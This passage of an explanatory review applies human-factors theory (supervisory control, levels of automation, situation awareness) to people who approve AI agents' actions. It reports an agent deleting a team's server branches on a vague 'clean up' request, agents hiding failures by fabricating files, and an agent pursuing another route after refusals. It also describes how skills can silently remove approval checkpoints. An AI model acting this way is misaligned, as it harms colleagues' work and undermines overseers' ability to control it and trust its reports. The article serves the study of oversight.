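# Situation awareness and supervisory control in the human approval of AI agents' actions

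## What an approval step asks of the person who approves

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to do things such as run a command, change a file, send a message or place an order. Many developers build in an approval step, where the agent stops and continues only if a person, here called the operator, accepts the action or plan it proposes. The operator may be a trained company employee working a shift, but is often the user who typed the request a few minutes earlier. The approval step protects people only if the operator can tell a harmful action from a harmless one before answering.

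Psychologists and engineers have studied people in this position since the 1940s, in cockpits, control rooms and weapon systems and later in cars. They call it supervisory control when a person sets goals for a machine, monitors it and occasionally corrects it, while the machine does the work. A pilot using autopilot is a supervisor in this sense, and so is a programmer who has handed a task to a coding agent. To step in at the right moment, the supervisor needs what researchers call situation awareness, which means perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and foreseeing what will follow.

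Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) apply this tradition to AI systems in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They divide oversight into monitoring and intervention, and say that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that action is needed and have the control to take it. An approval step gives the operator control through a "no" button, but the understanding has to come from the operator and from whatever the prompt displays.

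### A request to clean up old branches

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user asked the coding agent Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work in git, a version-control program. Programmers keep some branches on their own machines and share others with their team on a server. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete them.

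Anthropic gives three grounds for stopping this. The request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. An operator at an approval prompt would have to reach the same conclusion from much less information. Suppose the prompt shows only the command. In git, `git branch -d` deletes a branch from the programmer's own machine and by default refuses if the branch holds unmerged work. `git push origin --delete` removes it from the shared server with no such check. So the operator has to notice that this is the server command, although programmers routinely type its main verb, "push", to upload their work. Then they need to know whose branches these are and whether any of them holds work that exists nowhere else, neither of which is in the command. They also have to consider whether the user meant "old branches" to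 include those on the server.

An agent can overstep what the user would have allowed while still pursuing the user's goal. Anthropic classifies such cases as overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. The approval request may not look suspicious, and an operator who scans it for signs of an attack would find none.

The person who gave an agent its instructions has an advantage over any machine in knowing what was intended, but that person need not be the one who approves the agent's actions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that no model, however capable, can recover an intention that the user never wrote down. Anthropic's experience with an automated reviewer is consistent with this. In most of the misses that its engineers examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user's words covered it.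 Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish the person who delegates a task from the operator who approves or takes over and from the people whom the action affects. In the branch case, the colleagues who stand to lose work would never see the prompt.

### What the prompt shows and what the operator can answer

Wang and colleagues catalogued 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 had some form of approval during the run. The products differ in when they stop to ask. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code, in its Manual mode, asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, works inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an approval policy that sets when Codex must stop and ask. In both cases, the agent has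 usually read files, run searches and settled on a next step before it asks, so an operator who was busy elsewhere sees the request without having followed any of that work.

Some prompts offer only a choice of whether to allow the action. Others print the literal command, explain the risk, or display a file with the proposed changes marked. Wang and colleagues found that prompts give the most information for file edits and plans, and the least for the most common kind of request, a single-line command. Reading that line carefully may not help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports of trouble that it analysed, 31 involved prompts that displayed a command but not its effect on the user's files. These reports establish that a person can perceive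 everything on the screen and still lack the second and third parts of situation awareness. They don't measure how often operators make mistakes, because nobody files a report about an approval that turned out well.

The answers a prompt accepts also matter. The simplest prompts accept yes or no. Many products add "always allow", which is a different kind of decision because it approves future requests the operator has not seen. A few let the operator edit the action before approving it, or send back a comment. In the branch case, the operator would naturally reply with an edit or a comment ("only the ones on my machine"), and a bare "no" leaves the agent to guess what was wrong. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, then found the agent continuing with another approach and could not tell whether it still respected the boundary.

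### Actions, plans and interruptions

Approving one action at a time is concrete, because the operator sees the exact command that will run. But actions can be harmful in combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action that is acceptable alone can complete a sequence the user has forbidden. A user might let an agent read a customer list and post to an outside website, but never want the list posted there. To catch this, an operator who judges the post by itself has to remember what the agent read earlier. Approving each action separately can also produce many requests. Wang and colleagues estimate that a single task, such as "refactor the authentication module", can set off dozens of prompts.

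A plan replaces many of these decisions with one. Claude Code can research a task and present a plan before it edits anything. Anthropic says the operator can then approve the plan and let an automated reviewer check the actions that follow, approve it and review each edit by hand, or send the agent back to planning. The operator can also rewrite the plan in a text editor. Because the operator is judging a description written before the commands exist, much depends on its wording. In the branch case, a plan that read "delete stale branches from the team server" would expose the misunderstanding before the agent proposed any command. "Remove stale branches" would hide it, and an operator who approved that wording might later feel they had already agreed to the deletion.

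Being able to interrupt an agent is different from approving its actions. At an approval step the agent acts only after the operator agrees, which human-factors researchers call management by consent. Under management by exception it acts unless the operator stops it. Both are points on longer scales called levels of automation, and one product may use both. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, describe how OpenAI's browsing agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, and on sensitive sites such as email switches to a "watch mode" in which the user must actively supervise it. A stop button demands more of the operator than a prompt does, because the operator gets no signal to look. Deleting the branches would take seconds, and an operator who was reading something else would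 miss it. This is why Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

### Four possible outcomes

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an observer decides from imperfect evidence whether a signal is present. In an approval step, the signal is harm, and each request has one of four possible outcomes.

| | The operator approves | The operator rejects |
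|---|---|---|
| The action is harmful | Miss: the agent deletes colleagues' work from the server | Correct rejection: the branches survive and the user explains what they meant |
| The action is harmless | Correct approval: finished branches disappear from the user's own machine | False alarm: the finished branches stay and the user has to ask again |

Which row an action belongs in depends on the circumstances. The same delete command is harmless if the user did mean that server and knew what was on it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes riskiness as a subjective judgement that depends on context and on how much risk a person tolerates. Before counting misses, someone has to decide which actions were harmful, and for whom.

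Prevalence, the share of requests that are harmful, matters as much as how well people detect harm. In an invented case, 5 of 1,000 requests are harmful. An operator who approves everything is right 99.5% of the time but misses all five. A careful operator who catches four of the five, but wrongly rejects one harmless request in twenty, produces about 50 false alarms and has a lower overall accuracy of about 95%. Roughly 50 of their 54 rejections are mistakes, which is discouraging feedback for someone who is doing the job well. Prevalence also affects what a high approval rate can show. Users of Claude Code accept 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but without knowing the prevalence, nobody can tell from that rate whether users read the prompts closely or not at all.

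The consequences also fall unevenly. A false alarm immediately delays the operator and requires an extra message. A miss may do more harm, which may come to light weeks later and fall mostly on other people.

### An agent that waits

The main difference between an approval prompt and a cockpit is that an agent does nothing until the operator answers, whereas an aircraft keeps flying while its crew thinks. Fuel, terrain and other traffic limit how long the crew has to decide, and an investigator can often estimate that limit afterwards. At an approval step, the time available (how long the operator has before the decision must be made) is in theory unlimited and should always cover the time required (how long a sound judgement takes), which at first sight gives the prompt an advantage.

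Operators have less time for each request mostly because they have other work to do. They hand tasks to agents to make time for that work, so requests tend to interrupt it. According to Anthropic, developers face "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day, often in the middle of projects. At one minute each, 200 requests would take three hours and twenty minutes, which few people would spend. An operator who runs several agents at once also has to answer requests from each, leaving one agent idle while studying another's request. For this reason, *Oversight Has a Capacity* treats human attention as a limited budget. It contrasts a reviewer who faces five requests with one who has reached the three-hundredth routine approval and is ready to keep clicking. This decline in attention as requests accumulate is called approval fatigue.

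Operators can also be in a hurry to approve, because the task stops while they check and they are usually the ones who want it finished. *Let the Agent Do It?* says repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue, delivery pressure or a need to keep moving, and warns against taking them as evidence of trust.

A developer could impose a true deadline by putting a timeout on the request. A slow operator loses time if the request is denied when the timeout expires, but if it is approved, the approval step has become management by exception. Anthropic takes the cautious course in a related situation. When Claude Code runs with nobody at the keyboard and no permission mode set, it denies any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program grants it.

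At most approval prompts, the operator largely chooses how long to look. An experiment that gives pilots eight seconds can measure what people manage in that time. For approval prompts, researchers also need to measure how long people look when nothing forces them to stop.

### Law and products are moving in different directions

European law already relies on people being able to do this work. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The article also names automation bias, which it describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely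 automatically on a system's output. Human-factors researchers use the term for treating a machine's advice, or the absence of any, as a substitute for checking the evidence oneself. For remote biometric identification, the article generally requires at least two competent people to verify the result separately. It does not specify how much time an overseer should have or how many errors an overseer should catch.

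These duties are not yet in force. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, after an amendment in July 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that other EU rules already regulate. Annex III does not list ordinary coding assistants, so Article 14 would probably not cover the branch case, though it probably would cover an agent that screens job applicants.

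Meanwhile, some makers of agents have begun to remove people from routine decisions. Claude Code now starts most sessions with an automated reviewer in place of approval prompts, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate reviewer agent that can replace manual approval in Codex when the agent needs to leave its sandbox. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, so the operator makes fewer but harder decisions. Both the legal duty and the decision to automate depend on whether the operator can judge the proposed action correctly in the time available, which can be established by observation.

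## Theories of supervisory control

Theories of supervisory control predict where a person who approves a machine's actions is likely to fail, and therefore what observers should measure. Several of them began with research on undersea robots. In the 1970s, divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could build a robot that worked alone. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) looked for a compromise in which a computer would handle short stretches of the work under a person's direction.

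### The supervisor's cycle

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared supervisory control to an office in which a manager gives general directions, the staff work out the details, and the manager gets back a summary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) divides the supervisor's work into a cycle of five functions. The supervisor plans what the machine should do, instructs it, monitors its operation while making small adjustments, intervenes to stop a task or deal with an emergency, and learns from the experience to plan better. The adjustments take effect almost at once, whereas learning may change the plan only much later. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) adds a step for discovering that the machine has failed or finished, and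 Sheridan's short essay *Automation* makes diagnosis a separate step.

Someone who uses a coding agent still plans and instructs, but often in a single sentence, and the agent fills in the subgoals. In the branch case, the agent made the planning decision to include the team's server. Monitoring is reduced more. A pilot can watch an aircraft drift off its heading and correct it gradually, but an operator who relies on prompts sees the agent's work only when a permission rule makes it stop. Intervening at that point usually means refusing the action. The operator also learns less, because learning depends on finding out how actions turned out, and an undiscovered harmful action looks the same as a harmless one.

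Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example of supervisory control is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open". One button is enough because the operator can see the passenger. An approval prompt offers about as few choices, but the operator often cannot see what the choice depends on. A prompt that prints one command falls well short of the system Sheridan and Hennessy wanted, which would supply all the information a decision needs and no more, in the most understandable form, and would suggest courses of action or at least lay out the likely results of each.

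They also give a strict definition of supervisory control, in which the computer acts on new information by itself, with only blanket authorisation from the supervisor. An agent that works within rules its user set in advance fits this definition better than one that asks before every command. Much of the older research therefore concerns people who watch a machine run, and its findings need some care when applied to people who answer a machine's requests.

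Sheridan also drew the decision aid, which answers the operator's questions, separately from the controller, which carries out commands. He compared them to an organisation's research staff and its command staff. In a typical coding agent, by contrast, one language model does both jobs. If it misinterprets the request, its explanation to the operator is likely to contain the same error.

### Ten levels and four stages

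Sheridan and Verplank also ranked the ways a person and a computer can share a decision. The table lists their ten levels, slightly paraphrased from the later wording in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
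| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person |

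In the 1978 version, the computer at level 6 gave the person plenty of time to stop it. By 2000, level 6 allowed only a restricted time. The level number does not show how much notice an operator gets, although someone who judges well with an hour's notice might judge hopelessly with two seconds'.

An ordinary approval prompt belongs at level 5, in the middle of the scale, which makes it look like an even split between person and machine. The four stages correct that impression. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and argue that designers can automate each to a different degree. A radar system might collect and sort signals automatically, for instance, and leave every decision to an air traffic controller. Common agent settings look like this on both scales:

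| Setting | Level | Gathering and analysing | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt before each action | 5 | Agent | Agent, which presents one proposal | Agent, after the operator agrees |
| Approval of a plan | 5 for the plan, then 5 or 7 for the steps | Agent | Agent drafts; the operator may rewrite | Agent, with or without further prompts |
| Prompt that counts silence as approval | 6 | Agent | Agent | Agent, unless the operator objects in time |
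| Auto-approve | 7 if the agent reports each action, 8 if the operator has to open a log | Agent | Agent | Agent |

If no response to an approval prompt counts as refusal, the system stays at level 5. A system in which a reviewer program selects which actions to report to a person comes close to level 9.

In all four settings the agent gathers and analyses the information, and in three it also chooses the action. The operator at a per-action prompt can only veto, between the third stage (choosing) and the fourth (acting), but the mistake may lie in the first or second. If the agent looked at the wrong list of branches, or misunderstood which were finished, the operator can find that out only by repeating work they had delegated.

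Plan approval gives the operator more control because it comes earlier and lets them change the choice. A per-action prompt could also offer alternatives, such as deleting only the local branches or first showing who last worked on each one. That would move the prompt to level 3 and let the operator make part of the choice, but answering would take longer.

### Consent and exception

Charles Billings, a physician who studied aviation safety at NASA, approached the same range of arrangements from the pilot's responsibilities. He reasoned that the pilot must be in command because the pilot answers for the safety of the flight, and that a person can command only while involved and informed. Between manual flying and full autonomy, he distinguished management by consent from management by exception. Management by consent corresponds roughly to level 5, and management by exception to level 6 and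 above.

The theoretical case for consent is that it involves the operator in each decision before anything happens, and that a distracted operator only causes a delay. Exception suits work that has too many decisions for anyone to confirm, or in which waiting is dangerous, as when a car is about to hit something. Agents' work often involves too many decisions to confirm, but waiting is seldom dangerous, since a task like deleting old branches can be left for another day.

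The protection offered by management by consent depends on what operators do when they are not paying attention. In a hypothetical example, an operator attends to 30% of requests and recognises 80% of the harmful ones among them. If the operator leaves the other requests unanswered, only 6% of harmful actions go ahead (30% × 20%), but 70% of harmless actions stall. If the operator clicks "yes" to the unread requests, 76% of harmful actions go ahead, the same as under management by exception with the same attention. Consent is therefore safer than management by exception only when inattentive operators leave requests unanswered, and approval prompts give them an incentive to click "yes" quickly because doing so restarts the work. Simulator experiments have since tested how well pilots manage by consent.

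### Bainbridge's argument

Neither scale describes what happens to operators after months in the job. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, took up that question. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about chemical plants and other process industries, where people watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. The main argument has five premises:

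1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, chiefly watching the machine and taking over from it.
2. Taking over well requires practised skill, knowledge of how the process behaves and a current picture of its state.
3. People acquire and keep these by running the process themselves.
4. Automation takes that practice away.
5. The operator usually has to take over when something is wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running does.

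It follows that automation leaves operators least prepared when they are most needed. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Bainbridge supports with several observations. Experienced plant operators could bring a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, and people retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they seldom need it. Operators also need time to understand the current state of a process, and those who controlled plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, whom nobody could replace once they retired.

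A second argument concerns monitoring. People cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens, so they need alarms, and then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Even an attentive monitor has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task" if the computer was installed because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person. The monitor cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

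The first argument is somewhat weaker at an approval step. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and thought the real difficulty lay with processes that someone has to stabilise, such as an aircraft in flight. An agent waiting for an answer has already stopped, and the operator rarely has to steer anything by hand. Stopping can still cause harm, for example when a database conversion halts halfway and leaves the data unusable. But the premise about knowledge still holds, because a person who no longer remembers what a git command does cannot judge it, however long the agent waits.

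The monitoring argument applies to approval prompts in a changed form. A prompt acts as an alarm, so the user doesn't have to watch a quiet display, but most prompts are for harmless actions. Bainbridge's warning that a proliferation of flashing red lights would confuse operators fits this situation better than the half-hour limit on watching a quiet display. The user's task is also more feasible than the plant operator's, because users still know better than the agent what they wanted.

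*Ironies of Automation* is only a few pages long and reports no original experiment. About three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* examined case studies for the same problems and found that they persisted despite faster and more reliable technology. Because it drew on published or reported cases, it could not establish how widespread the problems were.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

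Bainbridge's operators lost skill because a machine had taken over their work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents and go further, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper reviews other people's research and reports no new data. They argue that users have to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's steps, and that the agent produces more material than users can follow. Users then fall back on quick, habitual judgements, and with long use they lose the skills they would need for careful ones. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success, training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careless approval even more likely.

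The best evidence from work with agents concerns the habitual judgements. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues of experienced developers who supervised coding agents. These developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became distant from the code they had to review. Developers' own accounts of tedious approval work are consistent with these findings. Researchers have also observed agents hiding failures by substituting sources or fabricating files, which can make review harder.

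Mitchell and colleagues support their claim about the loss of skill mostly by analogy. They cite research on earlier automation as evidence of reduced vigilance and of the out-of-the-loop problem, which laboratory experiments have examined directly. As evidence of weaker critical thinking, they cite studies of generative AI, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay with a chatbot is quite different from deciding whether an agent may delete a branch. The feedback loop is even more speculative. The evidence for it comes largely from research on chatbots, whose users prefer models that agree with them, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves call the loop "potential".

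None of this evidence comes from tracking the same people over months of approving requests to measure whether their judgement declines. It also doesn't separate two possible causes of decline, approving requests and delegating the work itself. A programmer who hands all their coding to an agent loses practice whether or not the agent ever asks for approval, while reviewing someone else's work is a common way to learn a trade. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that heavy users of agents tend to review quickly and may be losing some of the skill that careful review needs.

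Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They say a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. That is a good reason to think the task is harder, but it doesn't show that people fail to get better at it. Mitchell and colleagues accept much of a second objection, that better tools would help, but add that explanations can produce unwarranted trust and that no interface fully prevents fatigue over a long session. A third objection is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that developers train such models partly on human approval, the signal they think is deteriorating.

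Some remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose fit poorly with the older theory. They suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether the operator is still paying attention. Bainbridge considered a similar idea, artificially raising the rate of computer failures, but rejected it because operators would stop trusting the system. Airport-style tests with clearly announced rules might avoid this loss of trust, but they would have to be tried. Mitchell and colleagues also want to separate the overseer from anyone who benefits from approval. This would remove an incentive to approve, but also the person who knows what the request meant.

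Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, add a difficulty that was absent from the plants Bainbridge described. An agent that stores memories can behave differently from one week to the next without an announced update, so an operator's mental model of it may go out of date even if the operator's skills do not. They also warn that delegation between agents shortens the time a person has to intervene. These claims are also theoretical, since they reviewed 240 testing practices but did not assess whether people can supervise such systems, which would require experiments with human subjects.

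### The dispute over levels

A scale that divides a fixed job between person and machine may mislead if automation changes the operator. Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who research safety in complex systems, made this objection in 2002. They criticized the practice of listing what people and machines each do better and assigning tasks accordingly. They argued that a machine that takes over a task creates new work and new ways to fail, so designers should ask how person and machine will work together. For example, a programmer who has an agent delete branches may have to read its proposals, maintain a list of permitted commands, and reconstruct what it did while they were at lunch. A programmer who deletes branches by hand has none of this work, and the label "level 5" doesn't describe it.

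In 2012 the US Defense Science Board advised the Department of Defense to abandon levels of autonomy. It thought the levels drew attention to the machine's independence and away from its cooperation with people. It also pointed out that one system can operate at several levels at once. Coding agents routinely do this, reading files without asking while they wait for permission to run a command.

Defenders of the levels of automation can fairly reply that they never denied any of this. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote in 2000 that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and made its effects on human performance the main test of a design. Engineers have to decide what a machine may do without human approval, and the levels give them a vocabulary for that decision, though nobody meant them as rigid design rules. Experimenters can also test the levels' predictions by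 changing the level and measuring how people perform.

The levels have been least successful at predicting what happens in practice. Jamieson and Skraaning, who favour studying the problems that designers of real operating environments face, agree with a fellow researcher that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They write of a "frustrating discrepancy" between the models' predictions and practice. For an approval step, the scale is good for identifying when the decision is made and who has the last word, but it gives little help in predicting whether that person will decide well.

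Other researchers want to replace the single scale. Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as separate quantities and argues that designers should seek high levels of both. For example, an agent might delete branches without asking but keep every one recoverable for a month. On the older scale this counts as a loss of human control, but the owner of the branches could be safer than with a prompt. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, doubt that supplying the right information at the right moment is enough when work is uncertain and goals conflict. They propose judging a machine by its responsiveness, which includes noticing when a person has missed something important, but their measure is still under development.

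Levels of automation are still used to describe AI agents, sometimes in altered form. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) relates approval prompts and permission modes to the old continuum, and cites a scheme by Feng and colleagues that defines each level by the user's role. The paper also points out that the software around an agent enforces some checkpoints, while others depend only on a written instruction to ask. A skill, a reusable file of instructions that an agent loads for a task, can cancel the second kind. An operator may therefore believe an agent is working at level 5 when a skill they never read has moved it to level 7.

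## The theory of situation awareness and how it is measured

A level of automation specifies who makes a decision, but not what that person knows when making it. Mica Endsley, an American engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, published a theory of that knowledge, called "situation awareness", in 1995. The theory explains how people acquire situation awareness and why they often fail to. US fighter pilots reportedly used the term after the wars in Korea and Vietnam for the quality that decided air combat. Aircraft designers adopted it in the 1980s, and Endsley defined it formally in 1988.

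### Endsley's model

Suppose a pilot sees another aircraft on a display (level 1, perceiving), realises it is at the same height and on a converging course (level 2, understanding), and expects the two to meet in about a minute (level 3, foreseeing). Endsley's definition covers only things within "a volume of time and space", so someone has to decide how far that volume extends. It might be the surrounding sky for the next ten minutes for the pilot, but may include colleagues' computers and the following month for an operator approving a deletion.

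The model treats deciding and acting as separate steps that follow awareness. The pilot may understand the danger perfectly and still turn the wrong way, or turn the right way by luck without understanding anything. The levels build on one another, but people don't always reach them in order. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road expects a child to run after it, and so knows where to look.

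Attention limits the first level because people can take in only a few things at a time. Their goals direct their attention to what seems relevant, and conspicuous events such as a flashing light draw it elsewhere. Endsley thinks people need to alternate between pursuing their goals and responding to such events. Someone who attends only to the current goal works efficiently but may not notice that it has become the wrong one.

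Working memory, which holds a few items for a short time, limits the second and third levels. A newcomer has to use it to combine new facts with old ones, compare them with the goal and work out what will follow. Experienced people avoid much of this effort because they have mental models and patterns of typical situations in long-term memory. Recognising a pattern can give them the meaning of a situation, its likely course and a suitable response in a single step. Mental models also fill gaps with default values. For example, an experienced programmer assumes, without checking, that nobody needs a branch once its work is in the main version of the program.

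Similarly, people perceive what they expect faster and more accurately, but tend to misread what they don't expect. An operator who has approved forty deletions of temporary files will expect the forty-first request to be another. The model therefore predicts that experience helps most with ordinary requests and may not help at all with a harmful request that looks ordinary.

Situation awareness takes effort, even for experts. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* argues that crews achieve it through active attention and inference, and that designers should count this effort as part of the crew's workload. An approval prompt that takes one click to answer may look like a light task because the effort of understanding the agent's action isn't visible.

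### The branch deletion, level by level

In the branch case, the operator reaches level 1 by noticing that the branches are remote. The command `git push origin --delete` shows this, since "origin" is git's usual name for the shared copy of a project. Even level 1 requires some knowledge, because a person who has never learned what "origin" means can read the command without noticing that the branches are remote.

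Level 2 is understanding that colleagues use these branches. The operator might know that one teammate saves unfinished work to the server every evening, or that another is on parental leave and has left a half-built feature there. Understanding also involves comparing these facts with the user's goal, which was to shorten the list of branches, not to remove other people's unfinished work.

At level 3, the operator foresees that the deletion could destroy work permanently. Whether it would depends on facts that the screen is even less likely to show. A colleague who still has a copy of a branch can restore it to the server with one command. If the server held the only copy, the work may survive for a while in the server's internal storage or in a backup, and then disappear.

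The prompt's text therefore supplies only level 1, and the operator has to rely on existing knowledge to reach levels 2 and 3. Someone who maintains the server and knows that it keeps daily backups could soundly approve the command in five seconds, while a programmer who joined the team last week could study it for ten minutes and still have no basis for an answer.

A developer could put more information in the approval prompt, for example "Deletes 14 branches from the team server; 5 contain unmerged work by 3 other people." This gives the operator much of the information needed for level 2. A program can count the branches and look up their authors in git, so the operator doesn't have to trust the agent for those facts. A sentence such as "these branches are no longer needed" is only the agent's interpretation.

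Endsley also sorted failures of awareness by level. The table lists the categories as they appear in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, with an invented example of each from the branch case.

| Level | Type of error | Example at the branch prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data not available | The prompt omits who created the branches |
| 1 | Data hard to detect | "origin" sits in the middle of a long line |
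| 1 | Failure to observe | The operator clicks without reading |
| 1 | Misperception | The operator reads "push" as an upload |
| 1 | Memory loss | The operator forgets that a colleague asked the team to leave one branch alone |
| 2 | Missing or incomplete mental model | The operator doesn't know that local and server branches are separate |
| 2 | Wrong mental model | The operator believes the server refuses to delete unmerged work |
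| 2 | Over-reliance on default values | The operator assumes a branch untouched for six months is abandoned |
| 3 | Missing or incomplete mental model | The operator doesn't know what the server keeps after a deletion |
| 3 | Over-projection of current trends | Earlier clean-ups did no harm, so the operator expects none from this one |

Rewriting an approval prompt can fix missing or obscure data, but does little for an operator who clicks without reading. Wrong mental models are probably the hardest errors to catch, because an operator who feels sure sees no reason to look further. The classification doesn't indicate how common each error is at approval prompts, and only observation can establish that.

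### The task, the agent and the wider environment

A pilot has to know about the aircraft's automation as well as the flight. Endsley has extended this point to AI, and *Supporting Human-AI Teams* separates awareness of the work itself, of the AI agent, and of how the person and the agent share the work. For approvals, it helps to divide the work further, into the task the user set and the wider environment that the task can affect. Each has all three levels:

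| | Perceiving | Understanding | Foreseeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | The agent wants to delete branches | The user asked for a tidy-up and didn't mention the server | Whether this step will finish the job |
| The agent | It listed the server's branches and chose some by a pattern | It took "old" to mean "not changed recently" | What it will try if the operator refuses |
| The wider environment | The branches are on the team's server | Colleagues are still using some of them | Work without another copy will be lost |

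A prompt that shows only the command helps with only the first column, and even there it omits how the agent chose the branches. An operator can also know one row well and another badly. For example, the user who wrote the request knows the task best but may know less about the server than the agent, which has just listed its contents.

The second row covers more than it seems to. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US expert committee's report on research needs, mainly in the military, lists what studies of people's awareness of an AI system should cover: the system's status, goals and progress, the validity of its data, its confidence, its ability to do the job and its projected actions. An ordinary approval prompt gives only one projected action. The committee also thought people need to be aware of their own state, such as being tired or undertrained, so that they can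 hand a task to someone else. Few approval prompts let an operator do that.

In her talk *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley distinguishes transparency from explanation. Transparency shows what a system is doing now and what it will do next, and it supports awareness best. Explanation mostly covers why the system did something in the past, and it helps people build a mental model for later. The distinction is less clear at an approval step. "I chose these because nobody has changed them in six months" is an explanation, but the operator reads it before the deletion and can still correct the agent's mistaken idea of "old".

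Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) updates Bainbridge's argument with five ironies, which Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, presents to the petroleum industry in its feature *Five AI paradoxes*. One is that AI was still not intelligent enough for many of its intended uses, though later systems have made this partly out of date. In the other four, Endsley argues that as AI becomes more capable and adaptive, people find it harder to understand it, to compensate when it fails, and to recognise its limits and biases, and that fluent language makes its reliability harder to judge. If that is right, better agents will make fewer mistakes, but operators will be worse at recognising the ones that remain. The argument is theoretical, and a capable agent could also help by reporting its uncertainty or checking facts the operator would never have time to look up.

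### Awareness built up and awareness rebuilt

A pilot who has flown since take-off has been updating a picture of the flight, and adds another aircraft to it when one appears. An operator who returns from a meeting to find an approval request has to build a picture from what is on the screen and what they remember. Endsley's model covers both cases because it separates awareness, which is a state of knowledge, from the process of acquiring that knowledge. But the two are likely to fail differently. The pilot may hold on to a picture that has gone out of date, while the operator may stop building one too early, once the request looks familiar.

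Laboratory experiments have compared the awareness of people who do a task with that of people who watch a machine do it, and simulator studies have timed how long drivers and pilots take to recover. The National Academies committee attributes poor awareness among people who watch automation partly to lapses in monitoring and misplaced trust, and partly to systems that give too little feedback. Those explanations only partly fit approval prompts, because much of the information the user needs is new to them. The agent found out which branches were on the server while the user was doing something else, so the user has to learn this for the first time rather than regain it.

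An operator may be more like a person who joins a team partway through a job. The committee describes military teams that form at short notice, whose members come and go, have several duties at once and need frequent, efficient updates. It wants displays that help these people quickly understand what new information means for their own plans. For an operator, such a display might be a short record above each request of what the agent has read, decided and assumed since the previous request. Reading it would take time, and an operator who received forty of these records a day might well start skipping them.

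### Asking people what they know

Researchers who want to measure awareness directly usually ask questions. Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, works in a simulator:

1. The researchers interview experts about the job's goals and decisions, and draw up questions on what a person needs to perceive, understand and foresee.
2. They freeze the simulation at moments the participant cannot predict, and blank the displays.
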